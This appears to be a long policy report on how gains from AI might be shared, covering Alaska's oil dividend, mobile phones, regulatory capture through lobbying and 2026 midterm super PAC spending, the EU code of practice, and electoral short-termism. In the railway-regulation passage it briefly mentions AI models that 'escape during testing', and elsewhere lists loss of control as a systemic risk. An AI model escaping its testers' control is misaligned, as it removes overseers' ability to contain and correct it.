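Oil companies found a huge oilfield at Prudhoe Bay in 1968, on land owned by the state of Alaska. The state sold drilling leases for about $900 million the following year and soon spent the money. In November 1976, before the oil pipeline opened, voters approved a constitutional amendment by about two to one. The amendment puts at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and lease income into the Alaska Permanent Fund and prevents the legislature from spending the principal.

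The fund paid its first dividend in 1982, when each eligible resident received $1,000. The payment was visible, equal and annual, and Alaskans defended it. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, and 83% said no.

That protection did not stop Governor Bill Walker from vetoing about half of the money for the dividend in 2016, after oil prices had fallen. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year, because the constitution protects the fund's principal but not the payments. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as in 1982, but it bought less than a third as much. The dividend lasted more than 30 years before politicians cut it, and the fund has kept growing.

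Alaska is more relevant to AI than its size suggests because its voters obtained a share of oil income for everyone, and workers' bargaining power had almost nothing to do with it. Oil production employs few people for the income it creates. Voters secured the share before most of the money arrived, when no powerful group yet depended on it.

#### Mobile phones

The first commercial handheld mobile phone went on sale in the United States in 1983 for $3,995. By 2000 the world had about 740 million mobile subscriptions, and by 2010 it had more than five billion. Governments did not impose heavy taxes to achieve this, and few poor people received free phones.

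Poor users gained income as well as convenience. The economist Robert Jensen studied fishermen in the Indian state of Kerala, where mobile coverage arrived between 1997 and 2001. The fishermen began to call from their boats to find out which market was short of fish. Their profits rose by about 8%, and the price customers paid fell by about 4%.

Phones could spread this way because one mast could serve a whole village, whereas a power company had to run a wire to each farm. Prepaid cards let people buy a few minutes at a time. In most countries, several companies also competed for customers, partly because governments had ended state telephone monopolies and licensed rivals to use the airwaves. Where competition was weak, users were worse off. In Mexico, one company had about 70% of the mobile market, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimated that the country's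 poorly functioning telecoms sector cost the economy $129 billion between 2005 and 2009.

Mobile phones are good evidence that a useful technology can reach most people with little redistribution. They are much weaker evidence that control over it spreads as widely, because nearly all smartphones run software from Apple or Google, and these two companies set most of the terms on which other businesses can sell apps.

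### How much of this applies to AI?

Access to AI could spread as mobile phones did. AI is getting cheaper to use, and most people already own a device that can reach a chatbot. Timcke (2025), in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*, calls collective action the only effective protection against the concentration of wealth and political influence. That claim is too strong for access to AI, and he also describes a possible market with many small AI providers where nobody monopolises the tools. The claim is more persuasive for income from AI infrastructure and control over it, since Alaska's dividend and the cap on railway rates both required legislation.

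The mechanism that ended Engels' pause may not work a second time. In Allen's model, production needs both machines and workers, so more investment eventually makes workers scarce and raises their pay. If AI can replace workers outright, more investment will replace more of them, and labour's share of income could keep falling for as long as companies keep investing. Nobody yet knows how many jobs this applies to. In jobs where AI helps people more than it replaces them, Allen's mechanism should still work.

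Workers would also lose the ability to win concessions by striking. But people won a share of the gains from railways, rural electricity and Alaskan oil mainly by voting, and today's democracies already have universal suffrage, which British workers in 1780 did not. Votes may count for less, though, once governments no longer need people's labour or taxes. Bell and Korinek worry that a sudden loss of jobs could speed up the cycle in which inequality and weaker democracy worsen each other. They want governments to encourage unions and collective bargaining, particularly in the white-collar jobs that AI is likely to disrupt. This advice makes most sense while employers still need those workers.

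AI also differs from the earlier cases in speed. Concentration lasted 50 years on average in the railway, electricity and British cases, and people had decades to organise, lose and try again. Ownership of AI compute became noticeably more concentrated in less than two years. If AI made concentrated periods last 200 years instead of 50, a country would have broad sharing only a third of the time, even if its sharing programmes survived for a century.

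That number is an illustration, not a forecast, and some features of AI could make concentration harder to sustain. Railway track lasts for decades, but AI chips become outdated within several years, so their owners have to keep spending to stay ahead, and a newcomer can buy the latest chips without having bought the old ones. But the five historical cases are an optimistic sample, because concentration ended in all of them. Large landowners in parts of Latin America kept their hold for centuries.

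The railway case suggests that an AI law should define its regulator's powers clearly. The commission lost in 1897 because Congress had not clearly stated the commission's powers, and lawyers already disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape during testing. A similar gap in a law on access to compute could cause years of delay, during which customers would become more dependent on the existing owners.

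Alaska's order of events would be harder to copy. The state owned the oil before the companies pumped it, but no government owns a comparable part of the AI industry, so an AI wealth fund would first have to acquire assets.

The historical record also suggests that "lasting coordination" can come from a fairly short political effort, if that effort creates something people can see and do not want to lose. Farmers did not have to campaign every year to keep their electricity, and Alaskans defended their dividend mainly when someone threatened it. An annual payment or a public service can last this way, but fair terms for renting compute probably can't, because most voters would never notice if they disappeared.

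## How much influence does the AI industry have over its regulators?

Cloud companies, unlike most voters, would study every proposed change to the terms for renting compute. Theories of regulatory capture start from this imbalance in attention.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971, arguing that an industry usually obtains regulation for itself and that the regulation then works mainly for its benefit. Licensing was one of his examples, because a hard-to-get licence protects the companies that already have one. Dickinson quotes a much broader definition from Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the research, which counts as capture any process through which special interests affect state intervention. By that definition, a patients' group captures a regulator by persuading it to approve a drug.

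Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Someone who alleges capture has to say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry's efforts caused much of that shift. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, where the rules still help the public but less than they should.

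A large lobbying budget doesn't prove that the AI industry has undue influence over its regulators. Suppose an AI company spends $10 million opposing a safety test and the regulator drops it. If the test couldn't tell dangerous models from safe ones, the regulator was right to drop it, whoever asked. The regulator may also have acted on the advice of its own engineers, not the company's. Private meetings don't prove undue influence either, since a regulator that never met AI companies would know little about their models. Nor does a small budget prove that a regulator is independent, because an industry can get its way while spending little if officials already agree with it.

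The public interest is the hardest part to settle. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, who named 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, but there was little agreement beyond that. Someone who cares most about innovation and someone who cares most about safety can disagree about whether the same weakened rule is capture or an improvement.

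### How companies influence AI policy

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed people mainly from American government, universities and think tanks. They didn't contact anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed interviewees a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | How it can work |
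|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies tell officials that regulation would cost the United States its lead over China |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 | Lobbyists hold private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic research | 10 | Companies fund university laboratories and give them access to computing power |
| Control of information | 9 | Companies withhold details of how they trained a model |
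| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives and engineers who build AI |
| Media | 7 | Journalists treat company executives as the experts |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Investors promise money to candidates who share their views |

Agenda-setting came first because it determines which questions officials ask. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating the military using the military's own statistics. Other interviewees worried that voluntary commitments become the template for later laws. Congress could, for example, copy the terms of the September 2026 White House accord into law.

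Companies also control much of the information that regulators need. The European Commission, for example, learned of some of the 2026 incidents from the press. Research funding influences regulators less directly. Few universities can afford to train large models, so academics depend on companies for compute and may choose projects that the companies find useful. Even if nobody falsifies a result, a company can support researchers who already agree with it, and their views then reach officials more often.

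People also move between government and industry. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, became a shareholder and adviser at the AI company Mistral, then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the EU's AI Act. The final Act kept duties on general-purpose models but made them lighter for many open-weight models, so Mistral got some of what it wanted. Interviewees disagreed about how much such moves mattered in 2024, though some expected more people to make them once there were detailed rules to interpret.

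The counts in the table show which channels experts had noticed, not how well each one works. They also predate the election spending of 2025 and 2026, which would probably have moved donations up the list. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured. They mainly feared that industry would secure weak rules or none, whereas in Stigler's model established companies want strict rules that keep rivals out. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to limit competition, and one of them thought a regulatory barrier made little difference when a single training run costs billions.

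*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of regulatory capture in 100 news articles and found 249 instances of 27 mechanisms. It calls the problem an emergency but acknowledges that it did not measure how much capture occurs. The results depend heavily on how the articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of a sample from articles that experts had collected, but in only 3% of a more systematic sample from Reuters. The two people who read each article also often disagreed before discussing their choices. They had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

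### Evidence in public comments

Companies can also try to influence American agencies through public comments on proposed rules. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has warned of "information capture", in which companies gain an advantage by submitting more technical material than anyone else can deal with. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments from 40 federal proceedings on AI. They left out mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, used language models to extract citations, and compared commenters after adjusting for length.

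In comments to agencies, businesses cited less evidence than any other type of organisation. Comments of the same length from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses, so the industry makes some of its legal case to agencies through its associations.

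This is fairly good evidence that AI companies are not overwhelming agencies with studies through public comments, but it doesn't measure the companies' influence. Many of the proceedings had not led to a rule, so Tran and colleagues could not test whether comments changed anything. A company's comment may also influence an official without citing any studies, for example by describing an experiment on the company's own model. Research on other subjects is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors found that businesses have more influence on final rules than other commenters. But Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

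### Lobbying and election money

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to a count cited by Wei and colleagues. That year, 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry. Meta reported spending about $26 million on US federal lobbying in 2025, a figure that covers every issue it lobbies on, including taxes and children's safety online. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million, up from less than $2 million each in 2024. Companies have until January 2027 to file their last reports for 2026.

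Much larger sums went into the midterm elections of November 2026. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks focused on AI. The spending figures and results below come from NDTV Profit.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position on AI rules | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
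| Prominent backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future had raised $125 million by September, according to Scripps News (2026). Public First Action, a nonprofit in the rival network, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave the nonprofit millions of dollars on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. This condition may not reduce election spending much, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for other work and other donors' money for campaigns. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to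 an affiliated super PAC between April and June.

The AI industry's total election spending is higher than federal records suggest. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) notes that these records omit state elections, where Meta was spending $65 million against lawmakers who supported AI regulation. Public Citizen campaigns for limits on corporate money in politics, but its count uses official records. Nonprofits can also keep their donors secret. AI groups were still not the biggest spenders. The crypto industry's main super PAC spent $166 million, and Elon Musk, who has many political interests besides AI, spent more than $445 million.

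### Why the win rates mislead

In NDTV Profit's count, Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%, with two races involving Leading the Future's candidates still undecided. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't show that its money was more effective. A group that supported 40 candidates with a 97% chance of winning and eight with an even chance would expect about 43 winners even if its support changed no results.

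Sledge's analysis of federal records in late October found that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, where a party chooses its candidate. In a safe seat, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress, and fewer people vote in it, so money is more likely to change the result there. A donation after the primary can still gain a future legislator's goodwill, but the donor can't take much credit for the victory.

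A better measure would compare candidates who received AI industry money with similar candidates in similar races who did not. No such study of the 2026 elections exists yet. The individual races give some idea of what the money could and couldn't do.

The best-known case is the June primary in which Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, ran for Congress. Leading the Future's network spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost, though his supporters had spent nearly twice as much as his opponents. His defeat may still have frightened other politicians. State legislators considering an AI law now know that it could bring $8 million of attack ads. If the threat deters them, the industry spends nothing, and election records would show no sign of its influence.

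But the campaign also damaged Leading the Future. OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only publicly named Democratic funder, said he would not give again. The group then spent little on close general-election races, and several of the candidates it did support lost. Republican senator Darline Graham lost in South Carolina, a state Trump won by 18 points, although AI-linked groups spent $4.1 million to $4.8 million supporting her, depending on which groups are counted. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans that AI super PACs supported lost. *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News) reports that two Republican House candidates, in Montana and North Carolina, also lost after each received more than $500,000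 in support.

Exit polls suggest that voters distrusted the industry. In NBC's poll, two-thirds said that AI would do society more harm than good. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites a poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the 56% includes people on both sides of the issue, and voters often name several major reasons for one decision. Democrats also won across the country for reasons unrelated to AI, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) acknowledges that Republicans faced strong national headwinds. Graham might have lost even if data centres had not been an issue. AI money could not save candidates from a national swing, but it may be more effective in an ordinary year.

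Even winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's biggest beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails for AI.

However, the industry doesn't need a majority to stop a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one, while a bill's supporters also need the House and normally the president. A group that wants little regulation can therefore benefit greatly from a few friendly senators, even in a Congress that voters elected partly to restrain AI companies.

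### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a good case for the Carpenter and Moss test because the Commission published successive drafts. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that follow it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. The drafts came out in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code followed on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

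The code's first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. The March draft moved it to a list of risks that they could consider. Four risks stayed compulsory: attacks on computer systems, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested. Birhane and colleagues say successive drafts weakened the code until protections for human rights were optional. That describes the March draft better than the final code, which tells developers to consider fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks but still leaves discrimination off the list of risks that they all have to assess.

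The Act provides a standard for the public interest, since its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. The code's text clearly moved away from that standard, but it is much harder to show that industry caused the change. Developers certainly had access, since they had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting. In February 2025 Meta said that it would not sign the code as it stood, and Google called it a step in the wrong direction. But in public Google complained mostly about copyright and outside testing, and hardly mentioned discrimination.

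The law could also explain the change. The Act ties systemic risk to the special capabilities of the most advanced models, but even a fairly simple model can discriminate against job applicants. An expert could have moved discrimination to the optional list for this reason, without any pressure from companies. Notes from the drafting meetings might show why it was moved. Without them, the change is suggestive evidence of industry influence but doesn't pass the test.

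The copyright section is a stronger example of influence. Companies attacked it openly, and the March draft softened several of its commitments, which angered publishers and musicians. Whether this was capture depends on how much protection one thinks copyright holders should have. The companies also did not get everything they wanted. Most large developers signed the final code, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

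### Laws that passed over industry objections

A government captured by an industry would rarely pass laws that the industry opposes. Colorado, California and New York have all passed AI laws despite opposition from technology companies or their trade groups. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a provision from a budget bill that would have banned the enforcement of state AI laws, although large technology companies and investors had supported the ban. Two of the legislators behind the state laws, Colorado's Manny Rutinel and California's Scott Wiener, won seats in Congress in November 2026 with help from Public First.

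AI companies failed to prevent legislation in California, Colorado and New York, but they may have weakened or delayed it. California's governor vetoed a tougher bill by Wiener in 2024 after strong industry opposition, and signed a milder one the next year. Colorado postponed its law before it took effect. New York's legislature passed Bores's bill in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the governor signed it in December only after securing changes that cut that maximum to $1 million.

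Some weakening of a bill is normal in a democracy, where legislators often give opponents part of what they want. A smaller fine can also be reasonable if the larger one would hurt start-ups. So the state laws are as consistent with ordinary compromise as with weak capture. They are hard to reconcile with strong capture, since a reporting duty with modest fines is probably better for the public than no duty.

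The split between AI companies is also evidence against capture. Anthropic helped fund campaigns for stricter rules while OpenAI's president helped fund campaigns against them, so legislators could hear both sides from people who build frontier models. When a whole industry agrees, as tobacco companies did for decades in denying the dangers of smoking, officials have much more trouble finding insiders who will contradict it.

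But rival companies can still share interests. Both networks promote AI, and neither wants public ownership of data centres or high taxes on income from compute. Legislators might hear them argue at length about safety tests but say very little about who receives the gains. A company may also support a rule because it already complies. One of Wei's interviewees suggested that large companies like to turn their own practices into law, since this costs them little and forces competitors to spend money. Even if Anthropic's support for regulation is sincere, it could produce rules that favour the company.

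### Is capture a reason to avoid a central regulator?

Some writers think the risk of capture is a reason not to create an AI regulator at all. Dickinson argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Policymakers who know they lack expertise consult experts, most of whom work for the biggest companies. On this view, companies would have a strong incentive to capture a single agency with power over the whole industry.

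As an alternative, Ball (2025) proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers that chose to take part. Developers that met a body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over harm their users caused. The bodies would compete on cost and methods under government supervision. A captured national agency might fail everywhere at once, but if one of these bodies failed, the others could carry on.

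*Both eyes open* (2023) similarly argues that many private regulators with overlapping duties would resist capture better than one public body. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it, because its mathematical model of competing regulators does not include capture.

When developers choose who certifies them, a strict certifier may lose customers to a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, support private regulators but warn that those selling services to AI companies might help the companies cheat on the government's goals. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so this warning comes from inside the industry.) They propose well-funded government oversight of the private regulators. Officials would watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies, and could compare what each one reported. That would be easier, but it still requires a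 public body with expertise, money and independence, which critics of a central regulator doubt governments can maintain.

Credit ratings are a discouraging precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, ratings became more generous and less informative about risk.

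Having no regulator wouldn't remove the risk of capture either. Companies can still lobby legislatures and influence the standards that courts use to judge whether a developer was careless. If much of the industry wants weak rules or none, as most of Wei's interviewees feared, the absence of a regulator may itself be a result of capture. By Carpenter and Moss's distinction, even a weakly captured agency is better than no agency. Opponents of a central regulator therefore need to show that capture would be strong, and the record so far doesn't establish that.

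How a regulator or auditor is chosen and paid may matter more than whether it is public or private. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

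An AI law could copy most of this, with a public body assigning auditors and all developers paying into a common fund. Under the White House accord, each company instead hires its own auditor. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because a second inspector needs access to the same model and enough skill to test it, and few people outside the companies have both.

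## Do elections make governments too short-sighted?

A legislature could be free of industry influence and still put off an AI law because the costs would come before the next election and the benefits after it. There are three possible reasons for this. Voters may care less about a benefit the later it arrives. Politicians may prefer achievements they can claim before the next election, even if voters would have backed something slower. And a government willing to invest can't stop its successor from cancelling the investment.

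The remedy depends on the cause. Better information could help if politicians have misjudged voters, but it would do little if voters didn't care what happened in 2040.

### Disaster relief and disaster preparedness

The best-known evidence comes from natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in 3,141 US counties from 1988 to 2004. They looked at changes within each county so that lasting differences between counties would not distort the results. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but made no measurable gain where the government had spent more on disaster preparation.

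Preparedness was nevertheless good value. A 1% increase in preparedness spending cost $6.7 million and prevented an estimated $49.4 million of damage in the next election cycle, or $7.37 for every dollar. Flood defences keep working after that, though they wear out. Assuming 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year, Healy and Malhotra estimate the total value of a dollar spent on preparedness at about $15. That total is uncertain because the margin of error on the $7.37 runs from about $1.60 to $13. It is also an average over past projects, and the best unfunded project might save less.

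US federal disaster spending followed electoral incentives. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1. Counties that had supported the president's party received more relief than others, but not more preparedness spending.

These results don't prove that voters are impatient, because relief may be easier to notice than prevention. Relief often reaches a household as a payment, while a flood wall protects a whole district. Journalists also cover rescues, but they have no event to report when a wall prevents a flood.

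Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters want preparedness. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the opposite. Respondents also evaluated hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention increased a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. State legislatures put 11 prevention measures to voters in referendums between 1990 and 2022, and 82% of them passed, compared with about 75% of all such referendums.

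Both studies can be right, because the survey told people what each governor had spent, while few real voters know what their county received for flood defences. Politicians may also misread the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators typically think people care more about relief than preparedness. A politician who believes this has little reason to publicise a new flood wall, so voters never hear about it and can't reward it. Healy and Malhotra's results are still the better guide to how people vote now, since people who support a tax rise in a survey don't have to pay it.

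A government that tests AI models before release would have the same difficulty getting credit from voters as one that builds flood walls. If the tests prevent a cyberattack, voters won't know that it would have happened.

### Impatience or distrust?

Suppose a voter is perfectly patient but expects a 5% chance each year that politicians will cancel a programme or spend its money elsewhere. A benefit due in five years then has a 77% chance of arriving, and one due in 40 years has a 13% chance. The voter will prefer the earlier benefit, and a pollster could easily mistake that preference for impatience.

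In *Does Timing Matter?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2008) tried to separate the two explanations with an online survey of a nationally representative American sample. Respondents read about a reform of Social Security that would raise taxes and cut pensions a little now to avoid much larger changes later. The researchers told each respondent, at random, that the larger changes were 5, 10 or 40 years away. On a scale from 0 to 1, support was about 0.05 lower for 10 years than for 5, and 0.10 lower for 40 years than for 5. The 0.10 gap is about as large as the one associated with a college degree.

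People who trusted the government to use money wisely showed no detectable preference for the earlier date. But the researchers measured trust rather than assigning it, so trusting people may have differed in other ways. Telling some respondents that experts expected the plan to work barely changed their confidence. The published version, *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), attributes much of the discounting to doubts about whether policies will work and whether politicians will keep their commitments, and finds little sign of impatience.

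Later experiments by Jacobs and Matthews (2015) are stronger evidence because they did assign the institution at random. *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods* describes a proposal to raise the fuel tax to repair roads and bridges. Support was a third higher if local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would manage the work than if Congress would. Keeping the money for public investments in a separate trust fund also raised support. Handing budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little to reassure people.

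Distrust may not explain everything. In a Finnish experiment, people's trust in politics made no difference to how they weighed a delay. *A tragedy of the horizons* tested carbon taxes on 1,000 American adults and found that people's own discounting accounted for much of their preferences. Taxes that would start a few years later got the most support. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* warns that standard questions confuse impatience with dislike of risk, which may be one reason the results differ.

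Selfishness seems to matter less than one might expect. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, asked 2,405 people in Britain to choose between policies that would save different numbers of lives at different times. They preferred earlier benefits but cared more about the number of lives saved, and their support did not drop especially sharply for benefits arriving after their own deaths. Voters in these experiments discount the future moderately, and many would wait for a large benefit if they believed it would come.

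### The repeal of Biden's AI order

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The election determined when Biden's executive order on AI was repealed, but a disagreement over policy explains the repeal better than short-sightedness does. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order because it held back innovation, and voters then elected Trump. His side also had a long-term argument, that the United States could lose its lead over China if it regulated AI. Licensing rules for exports of advanced chips, which had support in both parties, survived the same change of president, though Trump later relaxed them.

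Biden's executive order was easy for his successor to repeal because a president can undo such an order with a signature but needs Congress to repeal a law. But the AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration set up to test models, kept working under a new name.

About 16 months after ending a compulsory reporting system, the Trump administration began building a voluntary one, under an order that gives the government early access to models. Both presidents may have acted on sincere beliefs about the long term, but the country still lost time.

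### Britain's missing AI bill

Britain is a better test of how the election calendar affects governments because one party has been in power throughout. Before the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. It won a large majority, and the next election is not due until 2029, so ministers had plenty of time to legislate.

Ministers repeatedly put the bill off. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that they had delayed it to align with the Trump administration. By June they wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which meant waiting at least another year. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress on the bill under Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister. A backbench Labour MP has introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligent AI, but it lacks government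 support and such bills rarely become law.

An approaching election can't explain these delays. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government is struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Britain also depends on American companies' models, which makes a dispute with Washington damaging.

But a distant election may have made the delay easier, because it would be several years before voters could punish ministers for the missing bill. A minister who hopes that AI will raise growth also has little to gain from imposing costs on AI companies early. The public record doesn't show how much of the delay came from such calculations and how much from honest disagreement.

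By autumn 2026 ministers had become more willing to talk about legislation. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, replied that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. A House of Commons committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and has listed ten gaps for it to close, including the lack of any legal power to access models or halt unsafe development (Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). Burnham did not need to wait for an election to introduce a bill. On 30 November his office said he would tell a parliamentary committee that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments" (Cyprus Mail's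 *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI*, 2026).

The election calendar had a clearer effect in the United States, where the House left Washington in September 2026 to campaign. It is a poor explanation for the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules, because the next European elections are not until 2029.

### Can a government bind its successors?

In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), Jacobs compared public pension decisions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. He found that governments were more likely to invest in the long run if they felt safe at the next election, expected large returns, and could stop organised groups from passing the costs to someone else. Labour was electorally safe in 2024, but that evidently wasn't enough to make it invest in the long run.

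Elected governments can plan for the long term, as Canada's did in the late 1990s. The federal and provincial governments agreed to raise pension contributions from 5.6% of covered pay in 1996 to 9.9% in 2003 and invest the surplus in a separate fund. Major changes to the plan need the consent of two-thirds of the provinces with two-thirds of the population, so a federal government can't divert the money on its own. By 2025 the fund held more than C$700 billion.

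Independent central banks are the most successful device of this kind. A government that sets interest rates is tempted to cut them before an election, even if inflation follows. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation but not clearly slower growth. Adam Posen objected that countries whose banks and savers strongly opposed inflation were more likely to make their central banks independent, so independence may explain only part of their lower inflation.

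An AI regulator would be harder to insulate than a central bank. A central bank can have a single target, such as 2% inflation, and anyone can see whether it has missed. There is no agreed number for acceptable risk from AI or fair access to compute. The fuel tax research also suggests that independence alone would not win public support.

Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Its 17 members study long-term issues, including technology, and respond to the report on the future that each government prepares. It normally has no role in drafting bills. It has kept these subjects in front of legislators for three decades, but there is little direct evidence that Finland passes more far-sighted laws as a result.

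The Welsh Future Generations Commissioner has more formal influence. A 2015 law requires public bodies to consider the long term and to explain themselves if they reject the commissioner's recommendations, though the commissioner can't veto their decisions. In 2019 the Welsh government dropped plans for a motorway costing more than £1 billion, which the commissioner had opposed. The first minister cited the cost and the environmental damage, so he might have dropped it anyway.

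Such bodies can also lapse or lose status. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and did not replace him when his term ended. Hungary set up an independent ombudsman for future generations in 2008, then reduced the post to a deputy's role in 2012. An arrangement meant to bind later governments needs protection from them, which Canada's pension fund has.

### Do autocracies and companies plan further ahead?

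An autocrat who expects to rule for 30 years has reason to plan ahead, but one who fears a coup next year may take what he can now. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and estimated that becoming a democracy raised income per person by about 20% over 25 years. More investment and schooling probably contributed, whereas we would expect less of both if elections made governments neglect the future.

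The evidence on climate is more mixed. Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer compared 185 countries from 1990 to 2004. Democracies made stronger commitments to limit climate change, but democracy's effect on emissions was ambiguous. Roman Krznaric reports in *The Good Ancestor* (2020) that democracies do better on average on an index of how countries treat future generations, though the result depends on which measures the index includes. These findings give little reason to expect autocracies to plan further ahead, but they don't show that democracies plan far enough ahead.

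Companies face short-term pressure too. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 American financial executives for a 2005 paper, and 78% said they would give up some long-term value to report smoother earnings. AI companies are unusual because their investors are paying for data centres that may take years to earn a profit. But even investors who plan years ahead are planning for their own returns, which may not reflect harm to others.

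*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes one such problem. A company sees AI produce plausible work and stops hiring juniors, which saves money at once. Years later, it has too few experienced people who understand its systems because it trained none. Rohde offers no new data, and some of his evidence is dated, including a METR trial in which developers using early-2025 tools worked 19% slower. But his point about training doesn't depend on slow tools, because a company using even a very good AI model could end up without people able to check it.

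### What if the effects arrive before the next election?

Most of this research assumes that a policy's benefits come long after its costs, which may not be true for AI. If the trends described earlier continue, the software tasks that models can complete would become more than 100 times longer within a four-year term. If jobs and public services changed nearly as quickly, politicians who ignored these changes would still be in office when voters noticed them. Elections would then push governments to act, much as voters near data centres have already pushed their councils.

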